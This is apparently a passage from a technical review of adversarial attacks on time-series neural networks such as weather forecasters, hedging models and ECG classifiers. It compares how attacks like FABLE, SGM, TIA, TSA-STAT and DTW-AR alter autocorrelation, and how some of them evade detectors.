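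These are all judgements by eye, which depend on the scale of the plot. A change of 0.1 standard deviations is hard to see next to a tall heartbeat but obvious on a flat stretch.

### Two scores for lost dependence

Deng and colleagues put numbers on the damage with $R_T$ for time and $R_S$ for space. For a window of $n$ maps with $M$ grid cells, the scores are

$$R_T = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{cells}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\left|\rho'_l-\rho_l\right|, \qquad R_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|I'_t-I_t\right|$$

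where $\rho_l$ is the autocorrelation of one cell's series at lag $l$, $I_t$ is Moran's *I* for the map at time $t$, and a prime marks the altered input. Zero means no change.

In these experiments $n$ is 12. A window of 12 values has no pairs 12 steps apart, so the last term of the inner sum is always zero. An $R_T$ of 0.110 therefore means an average change of 0.120 over the other 11 lags.

For scale, the $R_T$ between two clean windows of ordinary weather can be 0.33. This is the value when one window has 12 days of steady warming and the other has 12 days that warm for the first half and cool at the same rate for the second. The average for two unrelated windows of white noise is about 0.2.

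### Five attacks on weather forecasts

Deng and colleagues began with a feasibility study on their daily temperature and rainfall maps of North America. They attacked CLCRN, a neural network that forecasts the next 12 days from the previous 12. For temperature, they plotted the average autocorrelations before and after several attacks. Two forms of PGD visibly altered both the temporal autocorrelation and Moran's *I*, which measures spatial autocorrelation. An attack called ALA kept the temporal autocorrelation close to the original, but not the spatial autocorrelation.

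The scores come from a larger experiment that added two variables from ERA5, a global weather record. The ERA5 data have 2,048 cells and six-hour steps, so 12 steps cover three days, and the target model was FourCastNet. For temperature, each attack was meant to shift the forecast at a chosen place by 9 to 10 degrees without changing the forecast elsewhere. Each North American variable had 4,800 test cases and each ERA5 variable had 3,000.

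Deng and colleagues compared their own method, FABLE, with five others, none of which has a term that protects autocorrelation:

- Random noise: the attacker adds several random patterns and keeps the one whose forecast comes closest to the target.
- FGSM takes a single step along the sign of the gradient.
- TAAOWPF, originally an attack on wind-power forecasts, is a form of PGD that changes every cell.
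- STPGD, from research on traffic forecasting, applies PGD only to the cells with the strongest influence on the loss, here three quarters of them.
- ALA, from research on renewable energy, uses Adam, an optimiser that sets the step for each value from running averages of its past gradients.

The table gives $R_T$, with the average absolute change per value in brackets, in standard deviations of the whole dataset.

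| Attack | N. American temperature | N. American rainfall | ERA5 temperature | ERA5 solar radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.154 (0.062) | 0.164 (0.927) | 0.225 (0.171) | 0.079 (0.154) |
| FGSM | 0.128 (0.100) | 0.039 (0.075) | 0.175 (0.100) | 0.051 (0.082) |
| TAAOWPF | 0.104 (0.035) | 0.080 (0.267) | 0.079 (0.021) | 0.025 (0.013) |
| STPGD | 0.088 (0.027) | 0.071 (0.226) | 0.060 (0.023) | 0.018 (0.007) |
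| ALA | 0.035 (0.015) | 0.052 (0.126) | 0.074 (0.021) | 0.021 (0.005) |

On North American temperature, ALA disturbs the autocorrelation least, with a score close to FABLE's 0.029. The ranking differs for the other variables. STPGD has the lowest score of the five on both ERA5 variables, and FGSM has the lowest on rainfall. Only random noise keeps its rank, coming last on every variable.

Much of this variation comes from the size of the perturbations. All the attacks had the same norm bound, 2.5 standard deviations, but it was so loose that their average changes were far below it and differed widely. FGSM did well on rainfall mainly because it changed the rainfall least, but it also missed its targets by more than the iterative attacks did. Deng and colleagues point out that rainfall is highly skewed, so the iterative attacks needed large changes to turn a dry forecast into an extreme one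 or the reverse.

The comparison is fairest on ERA5 temperature, where the three iterative attacks made changes of nearly equal size, averaging a little under half a degree. ALA's advantage over TAAOWPF almost disappears there (0.074 against 0.079), so its large lead on North American temperature may come more from making smaller changes than from how it arranges them in time.

STPGD is no stealthier than TAAOWPF in the cells it changes. Its score on ERA5 temperature is lower because it leaves a quarter of the cells untouched, and these count as zero in the average. Dividing its score of 0.060 by 0.75 gives 0.080 for the changed cells, practically the same as TAAOWPF. On North American temperature, the same correction gives 0.117, which is worse than TAAOWPF's 0.104.

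How much an attack disturbs autocorrelation also depends on the variable. $R_T$ measures each cell against its own variation within the window, whereas the size of a perturbation is relative to variation across all places and seasons. FGSM moved every ERA5 temperature by about 2 degrees. That is small compared with the change as a cold front passes, but it can be much larger than the variation over three days of nearly constant temperature over a tropical ocean. Solar radiation rises and falls strongly every day in most places, so a perturbation of similar size disturbs its autocorrelation much less.

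FGSM and random noise damaged the autocorrelation of temperature the most, but both were poor attacks. On North American temperature, the total forecast error outside the target was 1,496 for FGSM, compared with 2.4 for ALA, and random noise missed the target itself by the widest margin. Their high scores are therefore weak evidence of what a competent attacker would do.

The spatial scores for North American temperature follow the same order as the temporal ones. $R_S$ was 0.121 for random noise, 0.112 for FGSM, 0.066 for TAAOWPF, 0.062 for STPGD and 0.046 for ALA. On ERA5 temperature, the three iterative attacks scored about 0.002. Temperatures on a global map differ so much between the equator and the poles that changes of half a degree barely affect Moran's *I*.

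### What the scores leave open

A forecaster who receives data can't compute $R_T$ without the clean original. Two clean windows can differ by 0.33, so an attack that moves the score by 0.1 could easily go unnoticed. $R_T$ is therefore a better measure of how much an attack changed the input than of how suspicious the result looks.

The estimates at long lags are also very noisy. In a window of 12 values, the autocorrelation at lag 11 is estimated from a single product, that of the first and last values. It has the same weight in $R_T$ as the autocorrelation at lag 1, which is estimated from 11 products and is a much better indicator of whether a series looks jagged.

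Averaging over lags can therefore hide a large change at lag 1. The deviations from the mean of any window add up to zero. Squaring that sum and dividing by the sum of the squared deviations gives

$$1 + 2\sum_{l=1}^{n-1}\rho_l = 0$$

so the sample autocorrelations at all nonzero lags always add up to −0.5. If an attack lowers the lag-1 value by some amount, the values at other lags must rise by the same amount in total. The sum of the absolute changes is then at least twice the change at lag 1, and with $n=12$ the change at lag 1 can be as large as six times $R_T$. ALA's 0.035 on North American temperature is thus compatible with an average lag-1 change anywhere from 0 to 0.21.

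The absolute values also remove the direction of the change, so an attack that smooths a series can have the same $R_T$ as one that roughens it. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the sawtooth seen in plots also appears in the weather data. FGSM changed the North American temperatures by more than random noise did, yet its $R_T$ was lower. Perhaps the signs of its perturbation stayed the same for days at a time, so that it mostly shifted whole windows up or down. Or the perturbation may have been a regular sawtooth, which might avoid the extra damage that random noise does in short windows through chance correlation with the signal. The autocorrelation of the increments is much more sensitive to a sawtooth and would help to decide between these explanations.

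### Price paths and hedging losses

He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, report much smaller changes in autocorrelation. They attacked a neural network that sets how much of the underlying stock a bank holds at each step to offset the risk of an option it has sold. The stock prices were simulated with the Heston model, in which volatility varies at random.

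The attacker has a budget for the whole set of price paths and can spend more of it on paths where the network is vulnerable. A perturbation size of 0.1 is therefore a kind of average over paths, and a single path may move further. The starting price stays fixed. The loss is the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst share of outcomes. The strongest attack on prices alone gave these results:

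| Perturbation size | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging loss | 1.928 | 1.964 | 2.043 | 2.136 | 2.447 | 4.577 | 8.075 |

He and colleagues found that the autocorrelation function changed by less than 0.005 for perturbations smaller than 0.1. Covariances between the prices at different times hardly changed either. For perturbations of size 0.01, the distance between the clean and attacked covariance matrices was 0.14, while the norm of the clean matrix was about 386.

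Attacks known to change autocorrelation only slightly raised the loss, but by much less than the larger attacks on the right-hand side of the table. At size 0.05, where the change in autocorrelation stayed within the limit of 0.005, the loss was 11% higher than on clean paths. At 0.1, just beyond the range where that limit applies, it was 27% higher. The loss quadrupled only at 0.5, a size with no reported limit on the change in autocorrelation.

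The definition of autocorrelation is also unusual. For each lag $i$, He and colleagues multiply every price's deviation from the mean by the deviation $i$ steps later, average the products and divide by the variance. If $r_i$ is the result, their autocorrelation function is

$$A(k) = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_k$$

which adds up the autocorrelations at all lags from 0 to $k$. In a running total, a fall at one lag can cancel a rise at the next. The cancellation can't hide much here, though. The change at a single lag is the difference between two neighbouring totals, so if every total moves by less than 0.005, no single lag moves by more than 0.01. A bigger uncertainty is how the study combined the paths. It doesn't say whether the differences were absolute, and averaging signed differences would let opposite changes on different paths cancel.

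He et al. tested the autocorrelation of prices but not of returns, the changes in price from one step to the next. Returns matter more for hedging, because the gain or loss at each step is the holding multiplied by the change in price. Prices also behave much like a random walk, whose autocorrelation is high and hard to disturb.

A rough calculation suggests how much the omission matters. The study doesn't state the starting price of the Heston paths, but if they have 30 steps and behave like random walks, a covariance norm of 386 implies a typical price change of about 1 per step. On such paths, a sawtooth of size 0.05 would lower the lag-1 autocorrelation of the prices by about 0.002 and that of the returns by about 0.01. Even the larger shift would be undetectable in a single path, where the standard error is nearly 0.2, and would show up only in an average over thousands of paths. A perturbation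 correlated with the returns could shift the autocorrelations further, but the size of that shift would have to be measured.

The perturbations in this study were small compared with the natural movement of the series, about a twentieth of a typical step at size 0.05. That probably explains most of the difference from the weather experiments, where changes of a few tenths of a degree or more could be about as large as the natural variation in a calm window. The hedging result shows that changes ordinary autocorrelation checks would miss can noticeably increase a model's loss. Training on attacked paths reduced the problem. A network trained with perturbations of size 0.1 had a loss of 2.255 at that size and 4.316 at size 0.5, though its loss on clean paths, 1.980, was slightly higher than without this training.

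### A yardstick from climate emulators

Research on climate emulators offers a way to judge autocorrelation without a clean copy of each input. An emulator is a neural network that imitates a computationally demanding simulation, in this case one that turns coarse global climate data into detailed regional weather. *EnScale* (Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues, 2026) compares the autocorrelation functions of generated and simulated daily series at every location, for lags of up to 20 days. Its main test period covers ten years, so each estimate uses about 3,650 values instead of 12.

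Two features of this test would also be useful for evaluating attacks. Schillinger and colleagues report signed errors alongside absolute ones, so a reader can tell whether a series has become too rough or too smooth. They also repeat the test after subtracting a 30-day running mean. The seasonal cycle gives any temperature record high autocorrelation, and removing the cycle exposes errors in the day-to-day weather.

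Emulators can produce too much or too little autocorrelation even without an attacker. The CorrDiff model uses one random pattern for all days, which makes its series too strongly autocorrelated. When Schillinger and colleagues drew new noise for each day instead, the variety of the weather became more realistic, but the autocorrelation was too low. Most of the other methods also produced too little autocorrelation because they generate each day separately. A version of EnScale that takes the previous day into account had by far the smallest autocorrelation errors of the methods that generate random weather. If a forecasting system receives data from an emulator, slightly low autocorrelation may therefore come from the emulator rather than from tampering.

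## Attack experiments with smoothness, shape and statistical constraints

FGSM, BIM and PGD limit only the size of a perturbation. Since 2019, researchers have also constrained its shape or required the altered series to share certain statistics with the original. None of the attacks below has an autocorrelation term in its final objective, and the studies report success rates rather than autocorrelations, so most of what follows about autocorrelation is inferred from the objectives.

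### Penalising jumps

Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, set out to remove the sawtooth that BIM leaves behind. They began with an attack of their own, the gradient method, and added a smoothness penalty to it. The result, the smooth gradient method (SGM), searches by gradient descent for the perturbation $r$ that minimises

$$-\mu\,D_{KL}\bigl(f(x),f(x+r)\bigr)+\alpha\lVert r\rVert_2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}|r_i-r_{i+1}|$$

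$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the classifier's output probabilities change, and the minus sign makes the attack favour large changes. The second term keeps the perturbation small. The third, which statisticians call a fused lasso, sums the sizes of the jumps between neighbouring values of the perturbation. All three weights were 1 in the main experiments.

The third term heavily penalizes a sawtooth perturbation. Over 100 values, a sawtooth alternating between +0.1 and −0.1 has a norm of 1, and its jumps add up to 19.8. A perturbation that is +0.1 for the first half of the window and −0.1 for the second has the same norm, but its jumps add up to only 0.2.

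Pialla and colleagues attacked InceptionTime, a deep network for time-series classification, on the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, the standard public collection. SGM changed the predicted class about as often as BIM, with a smaller perturbation on most datasets. The fairer comparison is with the gradient method, the same attack without the penalty, which had a higher success rate on almost every dataset. On the two datasets where Pialla and colleagues varied the penalty weight $\lambda$, heavier penalties led to fewer successes. They suggest that spikes and sawteeth help to fool a classifier, so an attack that avoids them succeeds less often.

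They measured the smoothness of the altered series by its average squared second difference:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t (x_{t-1}-2x_t+x_{t+1})^2$$

SGM ranked smoothest and BIM roughest. This score has a direct link to autocorrelation, because for a long stationary series it is approximately

$$\sigma_x^2\,\bigl(6-8\rho_x(1)+2\rho_x(2)\bigr)$$

For the autoregressive example with coefficient 0.95, the clean score is 0.205. A sawtooth of ±0.1 raises it to 0.365, while a slow perturbation of the same size raises it only to 0.207. The score therefore detects a sawtooth well, but it combines the variance and two autocorrelations in one number and excludes longer lags.

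### Slow drift in a noisy signal

A smoothness penalty limits the sum of the squared differences between consecutive values of the perturbation, so it does little to prevent slow drift, which can raise the autocorrelation of a noisy series.

This example adds perturbations of up to 0.5 to 100 values of white noise with variance 1. The noise has zero autocorrelation on average, and the perturbations are unrelated to it. The mixing formula gives the following averages.

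| Perturbation | Sum of jumps (the penalty) | Mean squared increment, altered series | Lag-1 autocorrelation, altered series |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Sawtooth of ±0.5 | 99 | 3.00 | −0.20 |
| Straight line from +0.5 to −0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| One step from +0.5 to −0.5 | 1 | 2.01 | 0.19 |

The single step shifts the autocorrelation about as far as the sawtooth does, but in the opposite direction and with about 1% of the penalty. It hardly changes the increments. A longer window is worse for the attacker, because the standard error of the autocorrelation shrinks while the step's penalty stays at 1. A shift of 0.19 is just below the usual 95% bound at 100 values, but about six standard errors at 1,000.

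Adding the same step to the autoregressive series raises its lag-1 autocorrelation only from 0.950 to 0.954. A smaller step of ±0.1, the bound in most of these experiments, would raise the autocorrelation of the white noise by only about 0.01. So smoothness penalties do not prevent drift, but this matters mainly for noisy data and large bounds.

A smooth perturbation can also change the true class of a series. Pialla and colleagues checked for this on about 20 datasets with a classifier that gives each series the label of its nearest neighbour. On most datasets, the majority of the perturbed series kept their label. On three, the classifier put all the perturbed series in a single class. The attack may have changed the true class of these series instead of fooling the network, which would make them weak evidence about robustness.

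SGM was easy to train against. After Pialla and colleagues added SGM examples to the training data, the attack's success rate fell on 122 of the 128 datasets, including 72 where it fell to zero. These figures cover only SGM, so they don't show how well the retrained networks would resist other attacks.

### Smoothing heart recordings with Gaussian kernels

Heart recordings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs) were an early reason to care about smoothness, because a square-edged ripple on one looks artificial. *ECGadv* (2019) replaced the usual norm with a smoothness measure when judging the size of a change. Han and colleagues built the smoothness into the perturbation itself, in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019). Their attacker adjusts a free vector $\theta$ and adds a blurred version of it to the recording:

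$$x' = x+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta * K(s_m,\sigma_m)$$

The star stands for convolution, which replaces each value of $\theta$ with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve of width $\sigma_m$, cut off at $s_m$ values. A very wide curve makes the weighted average a plain one, and a very narrow curve leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

Han and colleagues compute the gradient through the blurring step, so they search only among smooth perturbations for the most damaging one. Blurring a perturbation after it was finished would remove some of the detail that fools the network.

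*Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) reused the method and lists five kernels, from 5 to 19 values long with widths from 1 to 10. At 300 samples per second, they cover about 17 to 63 milliseconds. If each kernel's weights are scaled to add up to 1, averaging the five outputs shrinks a sawtooth in $\theta$ to about 4% of its size. Even if $\theta$ were white noise, the blurred perturbation would have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95.

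That preserves autocorrelation well at the shortest lags if the recording's own autocorrelation there is similar, but it does not protect longer lags. A regular heartbeat gives the recording's autocorrelation a second peak at a lag of one beat, or several hundred milliseconds, and the kernels are too short to span that lag. A perturbation that does not repeat from beat to beat lowers this peak roughly in proportion to the perturbation's share of the variance.

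The more recent *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) still uses Gaussian smoothing, but it argues for perturbing a compressed representation of the recording instead of the raw signal, then using a decoder to turn the result back into an ECG. The decoder's training on real recordings keeps the output plausible, including its correlations at both short and long lags if the decoder has learned them.

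### Limits that follow local variation

In *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) traced much of the visibility of BIM's perturbations to the flat parts of a series, where a perturbation of fixed size stands out. In one series they plotted, BIM made a nearly flat stretch fluctuate between −0.1 and 0.1.

Their trend-adaptive interval attack (TIA) scales the limit to the local variation. If $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation in a window of five values starting at time $t$, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest such value in the series, the limit at $t$ is

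$$\epsilon_t=\epsilon\,\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

The attack then looks for the perturbation that maximises

$$L_{CE}\bigl(f(x+\delta),y\bigr)-c\sum_t\bigl|\,|\delta_t|-\epsilon_t\,\bigr|$$

where $L_{CE}$, the cross-entropy loss, measures the classifier's error and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only once the classifier is already wrong, which leaves the attack free to search widely at first. As written, it discourages changes below the local limit as well as above it.

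A second technique, interval selection, restricts the attack to a few stretches of the series. TIA sums the gradient over every window of five values and changes only the stretches where the sum exceeds a threshold. If the attack has not succeeded halfway through its 20 steps, TIA lowers the threshold.

Interval selection probably reduces the sawtooth as a side effect. The sum keeps the signs of the gradients, so five gradients of equal size with alternating signs add up to one fifth of the total they would reach with matching signs. TIA therefore favours stretches where the attack pushes neighbouring values in the same direction.

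Kim and colleagues tested the attack on 55 UCR datasets with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and three kinds of network. Their detector was a support vector machine, a standard classifier, that took two measures of irregularity as input. Sample entropy rises when short patterns stop repeating, and detrended fluctuation analysis measures how far the running total of a series strays from straight lines fitted to short pieces of it. In the table, a detection rate of 50% is no better than guessing, and an attack succeeds only if it evades the detector and fools the network.

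| Network | Detection rate: FGSM | BIM | TIA | Success past detector: FGSM | BIM | TIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 88% | 87% | 62% | 6% | 7% | 41% |
| Convolutional | 87% | 81% | 64% | 6% | 16% | 53% |
| LSTM | 85% | 78% | 61% | 6% | 15% | 44% |

Without a detector, TIA's constraints made it fool the networks only slightly less often than BIM. Most of its improvement in evading detection came from changing fewer values. On the convolutional network, interval selection alone lowered the detection rate from BIM's 81% to 65%, the adaptive limit alone lowered it to 69%, and the two together lowered it to 64%.

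TIA has the best indirect evidence on autocorrelation of any attack in this group. For a stationary series, the average squared fluctuation in the second measure depends only on the variance and the autocorrelations at lags shorter than the window. Kim and colleagues used windows of three to nine values and found that TIA kept the distribution of this measure close to that of the clean data on most datasets. A large change in autocorrelation at short lags would normally have altered this distribution, though changes at different lags could offset one another.

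In one example, TIA fooled the network by changing 5 of 128 values. Five changes of at most 0.1 have a variance of about 0.0004 when averaged over the series, which is negligible if the series has variance 1. The effect is larger in a short window around the changed values, because the objective doesn't fix the signs of the changes within a selected stretch.

### Clipping by cosine similarity

Shen and Li's temporal-characteristics attack changes the clipping step of BIM. According to Su and colleagues, the new step compares cosine similarities instead of values. The cosine similarity of two series is the sum of the products of their values, divided by the product of their norms. It equals 1 when one series is a positive multiple of the other.

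*Targeted Manipulation* (2025), a study of attacks on financial series, describes a rule that its attack applies after each update. The attack keeps the altered series only if it is more similar to the original than a copy of the original with $\epsilon$ added to every value. Otherwise, the copy replaces the altered series. The attack then repeats the comparison with $\epsilon$ subtracted instead.

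Cosine similarity does not depend on the order of the values, as long as both series undergo the same reordering. That makes it a poor guide to temporal structure. With the series 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 2 and changes of ±0.5, a sawtooth and a slow perturbation (four pluses, then four minuses) have exactly the same similarity to the original:

| Altered series | Cosine similarity | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
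|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.500 |
| Sawtooth of ±0.5 | 0.9933 | 0.375 |
| Four pluses, four minuses | 0.9933 | 0.511 |
| 0.5 added to every value | 0.9993 | 0.500 |

The replacement step protects the autocorrelation more than the similarity measure does. Both perturbations fall short of 0.9993, so the rule would discard them and return the original raised by 0.5, which has the same autocorrelation as the original. The rule would keep a sawtooth only if it were smaller than about ±0.16. For series whose mean is far from zero, such as prices, the rule therefore tends to leave changes that are either small or nearly constant across the window.

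However, the method may shift the next window in the opposite direction, so it has the same inconsistency between windows that Su and colleagues criticise in standard attacks.

### Holding summary statistics fixed

Norm bounds are also weak for time series because real series from different classes can lie very close together. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, found pairs of series from different classes in the Chlorine Concentration dataset that were at most 0.3 apart. FGSM with $\epsilon=0.3$ moved series by about the same distance. An altered series may therefore belong to the other class, in which case training on it with its original label teaches the network a wrong label.

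Their attack, TSA-STAT, replaces the bound on values with bounds on statistics. It minimises the sum of two losses. One is low when the classifier gives the attacker's target class a higher score than every other class, and it stops rewarding a larger lead beyond 20 points. The other is

$$\sum_i \bigl\lvert S_i(x')-S_i(x)\bigr\rvert$$

where each $S_i$ is one statistic of the series. For recordings with several channels, the largest difference across channels counts.

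Belkhouja and Doppa began with nine candidate statistics, including autocorrelation. They tested which ones the optimiser could match on part of a dataset of phone motion recordings, and removed those that converged poorly. To save computing time, they limited each final set to four statistics. Both sets leave out autocorrelation and contain the mean, standard deviation and root mean square, plus either skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) or kurtosis (how heavy its tails are).

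There are effectively only three constraints, because the squared root mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance. Matching the mean and standard deviation therefore also matches the root mean square.

None of these statistics depends on the order of the values, so TSA-STAT would not penalize the rearrangement of the hump series that lowered its lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.5 to −0.8. It also does not separately limit how far individual values may move. The study could have included autocorrelations at chosen lags as further statistics $S_i$ without changing the definition.

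The other novelty is the form of the change. Instead of adding a perturbation, TSA-STAT computes

$$x'_t=a_{0,t}+a_{1,t}\,x_t+a_{2,t}\,x_t^2$$

with separate coefficients at every time step. Belkhouja and Doppa argue that polynomials reach adversarial examples that addition cannot. For a single series this can't be right, because adding $\delta=x'-x$ produces any $x'$ whatever. The polynomial has a real advantage when one set of coefficients must work on many series, since its effect then varies with the input and the effect of a fixed $\delta$ does not.

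On two multi-channel activity datasets, TSA-STAT made classifiers predict the attacker's chosen class at least 70% of the time in most settings, including tests on networks that were not used to create the attack. It did worse on Chlorine Concentration and on a set of synthetic control charts. Across nine datasets, its success rate against an LSTM network that was not used to create the attack ranged from 5.7% to 89%.

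Training on the altered series did not harm accuracy on clean data, and in one case raised it from 83% to 96%. Training on examples from FGSM, PGD and another norm-based attack lowered accuracy on some datasets. Belkhouja and Doppa take this as evidence that their examples keep their true class. The results support that claim reasonably well, but a series can keep its class and still have an autocorrelation that no sensor would record.

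### Distances that allow stretching

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series after stretching and compressing time to line up their features. It pairs each value of one series with one or more values of the other, in time order, and uses the pairing with the smallest total distance. Two recordings of the same gesture at slightly different speeds are close under DTW, even if their values at each time step are far apart.

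Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, built an attack on this distance, called DTW-AR. Finding the best pairing at every step would be slow, so the attack draws one pairing $P$ at random and keeps it. The distance along any fixed pairing is at least as large as the DTW distance, so making it small is enough. To the classification loss, the attack adds

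$$\alpha_1\,\mathrm{dist}_P(x,x')-\alpha_2\,\mathrm{dist}_{\mathrm{diag}}(x,x')$$

The second distance compares values at the same time step, as an ordinary norm does. Because this distance is subtracted, the attack favours series that are close to the original after warping but far from it otherwise. Training against norm-bounded attacks protects least against such series. Both weights were 0.5.

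With full knowledge of the network, DTW-AR made it predict the chosen class for every input on the five datasets that Belkhouja and colleagues present in detail. Different random pairings gave different adversarial examples for the same series, which is useful for training. On a heartbeat dataset, training with these examples raised accuracy on clean data from 70% to 75%. Pairings far from the diagonal made the altered series look unlike the original, so the attack draws pairings only from a band around the diagonal.

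Bounding the DTW distance does not protect autocorrelation. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that every series within a given Euclidean distance of the original is also within the same DTW distance, so a DTW bound permits every sawtooth perturbation that the corresponding Euclidean bound permits, along with other perturbations.

Warping can also change the autocorrelation without adding any DTW distance. The series 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 have a DTW distance of zero, because both go from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again. They have the same mean, variance and lag-1 autocorrelation (0.125), but the lag-2 autocorrelation is −0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Changing a regular rhythm into an irregular one like this may be realistic for gestures, whose speed varies naturally, but it isn't for signals with a fixed clock, such as daily temperature or mains voltage.

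### Attacks that learn to hide

All the constraints so far are rules that a researcher wrote down. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, let a second network supply the rule. They train this discriminator $D$ to estimate the probability that a series has been attacked. They start with strong attacks, which are easy to spot, and cut the strength by 20% at a time until the discriminator's accuracy is no longer above 90%. Then they freeze it and attack both networks at once, following the gradient of

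$$L_{\mathrm{target}}\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)-\alpha\log D(x)$$

The first term rises as the classifier's predictions get worse, and the second rises as the discriminator rates the series as more likely to be clean. A variant takes the harmonic mean of the two terms, so it needs no weight $\alpha$.

Sokerin and colleagues ran the attacks on six UCR datasets and four types of network. They score efficiency as 1 minus the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal class sizes) and concealability as 1 minus the discriminator's. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two. Averages over all datasets and networks were:

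| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
| SGM | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
| With discriminator, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.786 |
| With discriminator, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

Concealment reduced the weighted-sum version's efficiency by 0.117. SGM's efficiency fell by twice as much, and SGM was still easier to detect, which suggests that a fixed smoothness rule weakens the attack more than necessary.

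However, the comparison gives the new attacks an advantage. They are optimised against the same discriminator that measures their concealability, whereas SGM has no access to the discriminator that scores it. A fresh discriminator trained on the concealed examples would be a stricter test. Sokerin and colleagues also report, for every attack, only the iteration and settings with the best overall score. The method did poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps the ones that help.

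A discriminator protects autocorrelation only to the extent that it has learned to use autocorrelation. Neural networks easily detect a sawtooth, so the attack probably suppresses it, and the plotted examples do have fewer visible artefacts. Slow drift is much rarer in the attacks the discriminator trained on, so there is less reason to expect protection against it.

*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) instead speeds up the attack by training a second network, a generator $G$, to produce the whole perturbation in one pass. The attack needs no gradients after training. During training, the perturbation is $\epsilon\tanh(G(x))$, which varies smoothly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The finished attack uses $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(G(x))$ to take advantage of the full bound. An iterative version, iGENADA, applies the generator several times with smaller steps.

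The table gives the share of predictions that changed on three two-class datasets, with $\epsilon$ between 0.3 and 0.4. The GENADA and iGENADA figures are for the best of several generators.

| Dataset and target network | Iterative FGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 0.113 | 0.185 | 0.674 |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 0.674 | 0.661 | 0.572 |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 0.887 | 0.456 | 0.744 |
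| GunPoint, LSTM | 0.820 | 0.713 | 0.773 |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 0.969 | 0.773 | 0.907 |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 0.989 | 0.873 | 0.773 |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 0.873 | 0.789 | 0.757 |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 0.893 | 0.951 | 0.900 |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.530 |

The faster attack is weaker than iterative FGSM in six of the nine comparisons. Baronov and colleagues report that its perturbations are sometimes smoother than those of iterative FGSM and sometimes more conspicuous, and they suggest adding a discriminator in future work.

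Because of the sign function, GENADA's effect on autocorrelation depends almost entirely on how often the perturbation changes sign. If the perturbation is positive about as often as negative and flips at a fraction $q$ of the steps, its lag-1 autocorrelation is about $1-2q$. With $\epsilon=0.3$ and a clean series of variance 1, the perturbation accounts for 8% of the total variance. A clean autocorrelation of 0.95 would then stay at 0.95 if the sign flipped once in 40 steps, fall to 0.87 if it flipped at random, and to 0.79 if it flipped at every step.

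Even if a generator learned smooth perturbations, the sign function would make the finished attack less smooth by turning each gentle slope through zero into a sudden jump of $2\epsilon$, or 0.6. A third version of the attack avoids these jumps. It trains the generator to imitate stored iterative FGSM perturbations and keeps the tanh function throughout, because a generator that can output only the two extreme values cannot reproduce the intermediate ones. On Strawberry, the largest of the three datasets, the best of these generators nearly matched iterative FGSM.

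## Attacks that perturb frequency or wavelet components

An attack can also limit a perturbation by frequency. It transforms the series into slow and fast components, changes some more than others, and then inverts the transform. FABLE, the attack on weather forecasts, does this with wavelets.

### FABLE's eight sub-bands

In a single series, the Haar transform replaces each pair of neighbouring values with a sum and a difference. FABLE applies the transform to weather maps along time and along the rows and columns of the grid, so it works on blocks of eight values, each a 2 × 2 square of grid cells at two consecutive time steps.

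A block of four values is easier to follow. Suppose two neighbouring cells have these temperatures on two days:

| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Day 2 | 13 | 17 |

The transform gives four coefficients:

- The overall level is (10 + 12 + 13 + 17)/2 = 26.
- The difference between the days is (10 + 12 − 13 − 17)/2 = −4.
- The difference between the cells is (10 − 12 + 13 − 17)/2 = −3.
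- The change in that difference from one day to the next is (10 − 12 − 13 + 17)/2 = 1.

The same kind of sum recovers the temperatures from the coefficients. For cell A on day 1, the temperature is (26 − 4 − 3 + 1)/2 = 10. An attacker who raises the last coefficient from 1 to 1.4 changes the temperatures to 10.2, 11.8, 12.8 and 17.2. Raising the first coefficient by 0.4 instead adds 0.2 to all four temperatures.

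Eight values give eight coefficients, and the divisor is $\sqrt8$ instead of 2. All the coefficients of one kind form a sub-band, named with three letters for time, row and column. L means a sum and H means a difference. HLL, for example, contains differences over time, summed over the four cells.

### Penalties, reconstruction and clipping

FABLE searches for altered coefficients $C'$ that minimise

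$$\mathrm{RMSE}\bigl(g(x'),\,y'\bigr)+\lambda\sum_f \omega_f\,\lVert C'_f-C_f\rVert_2^2$$

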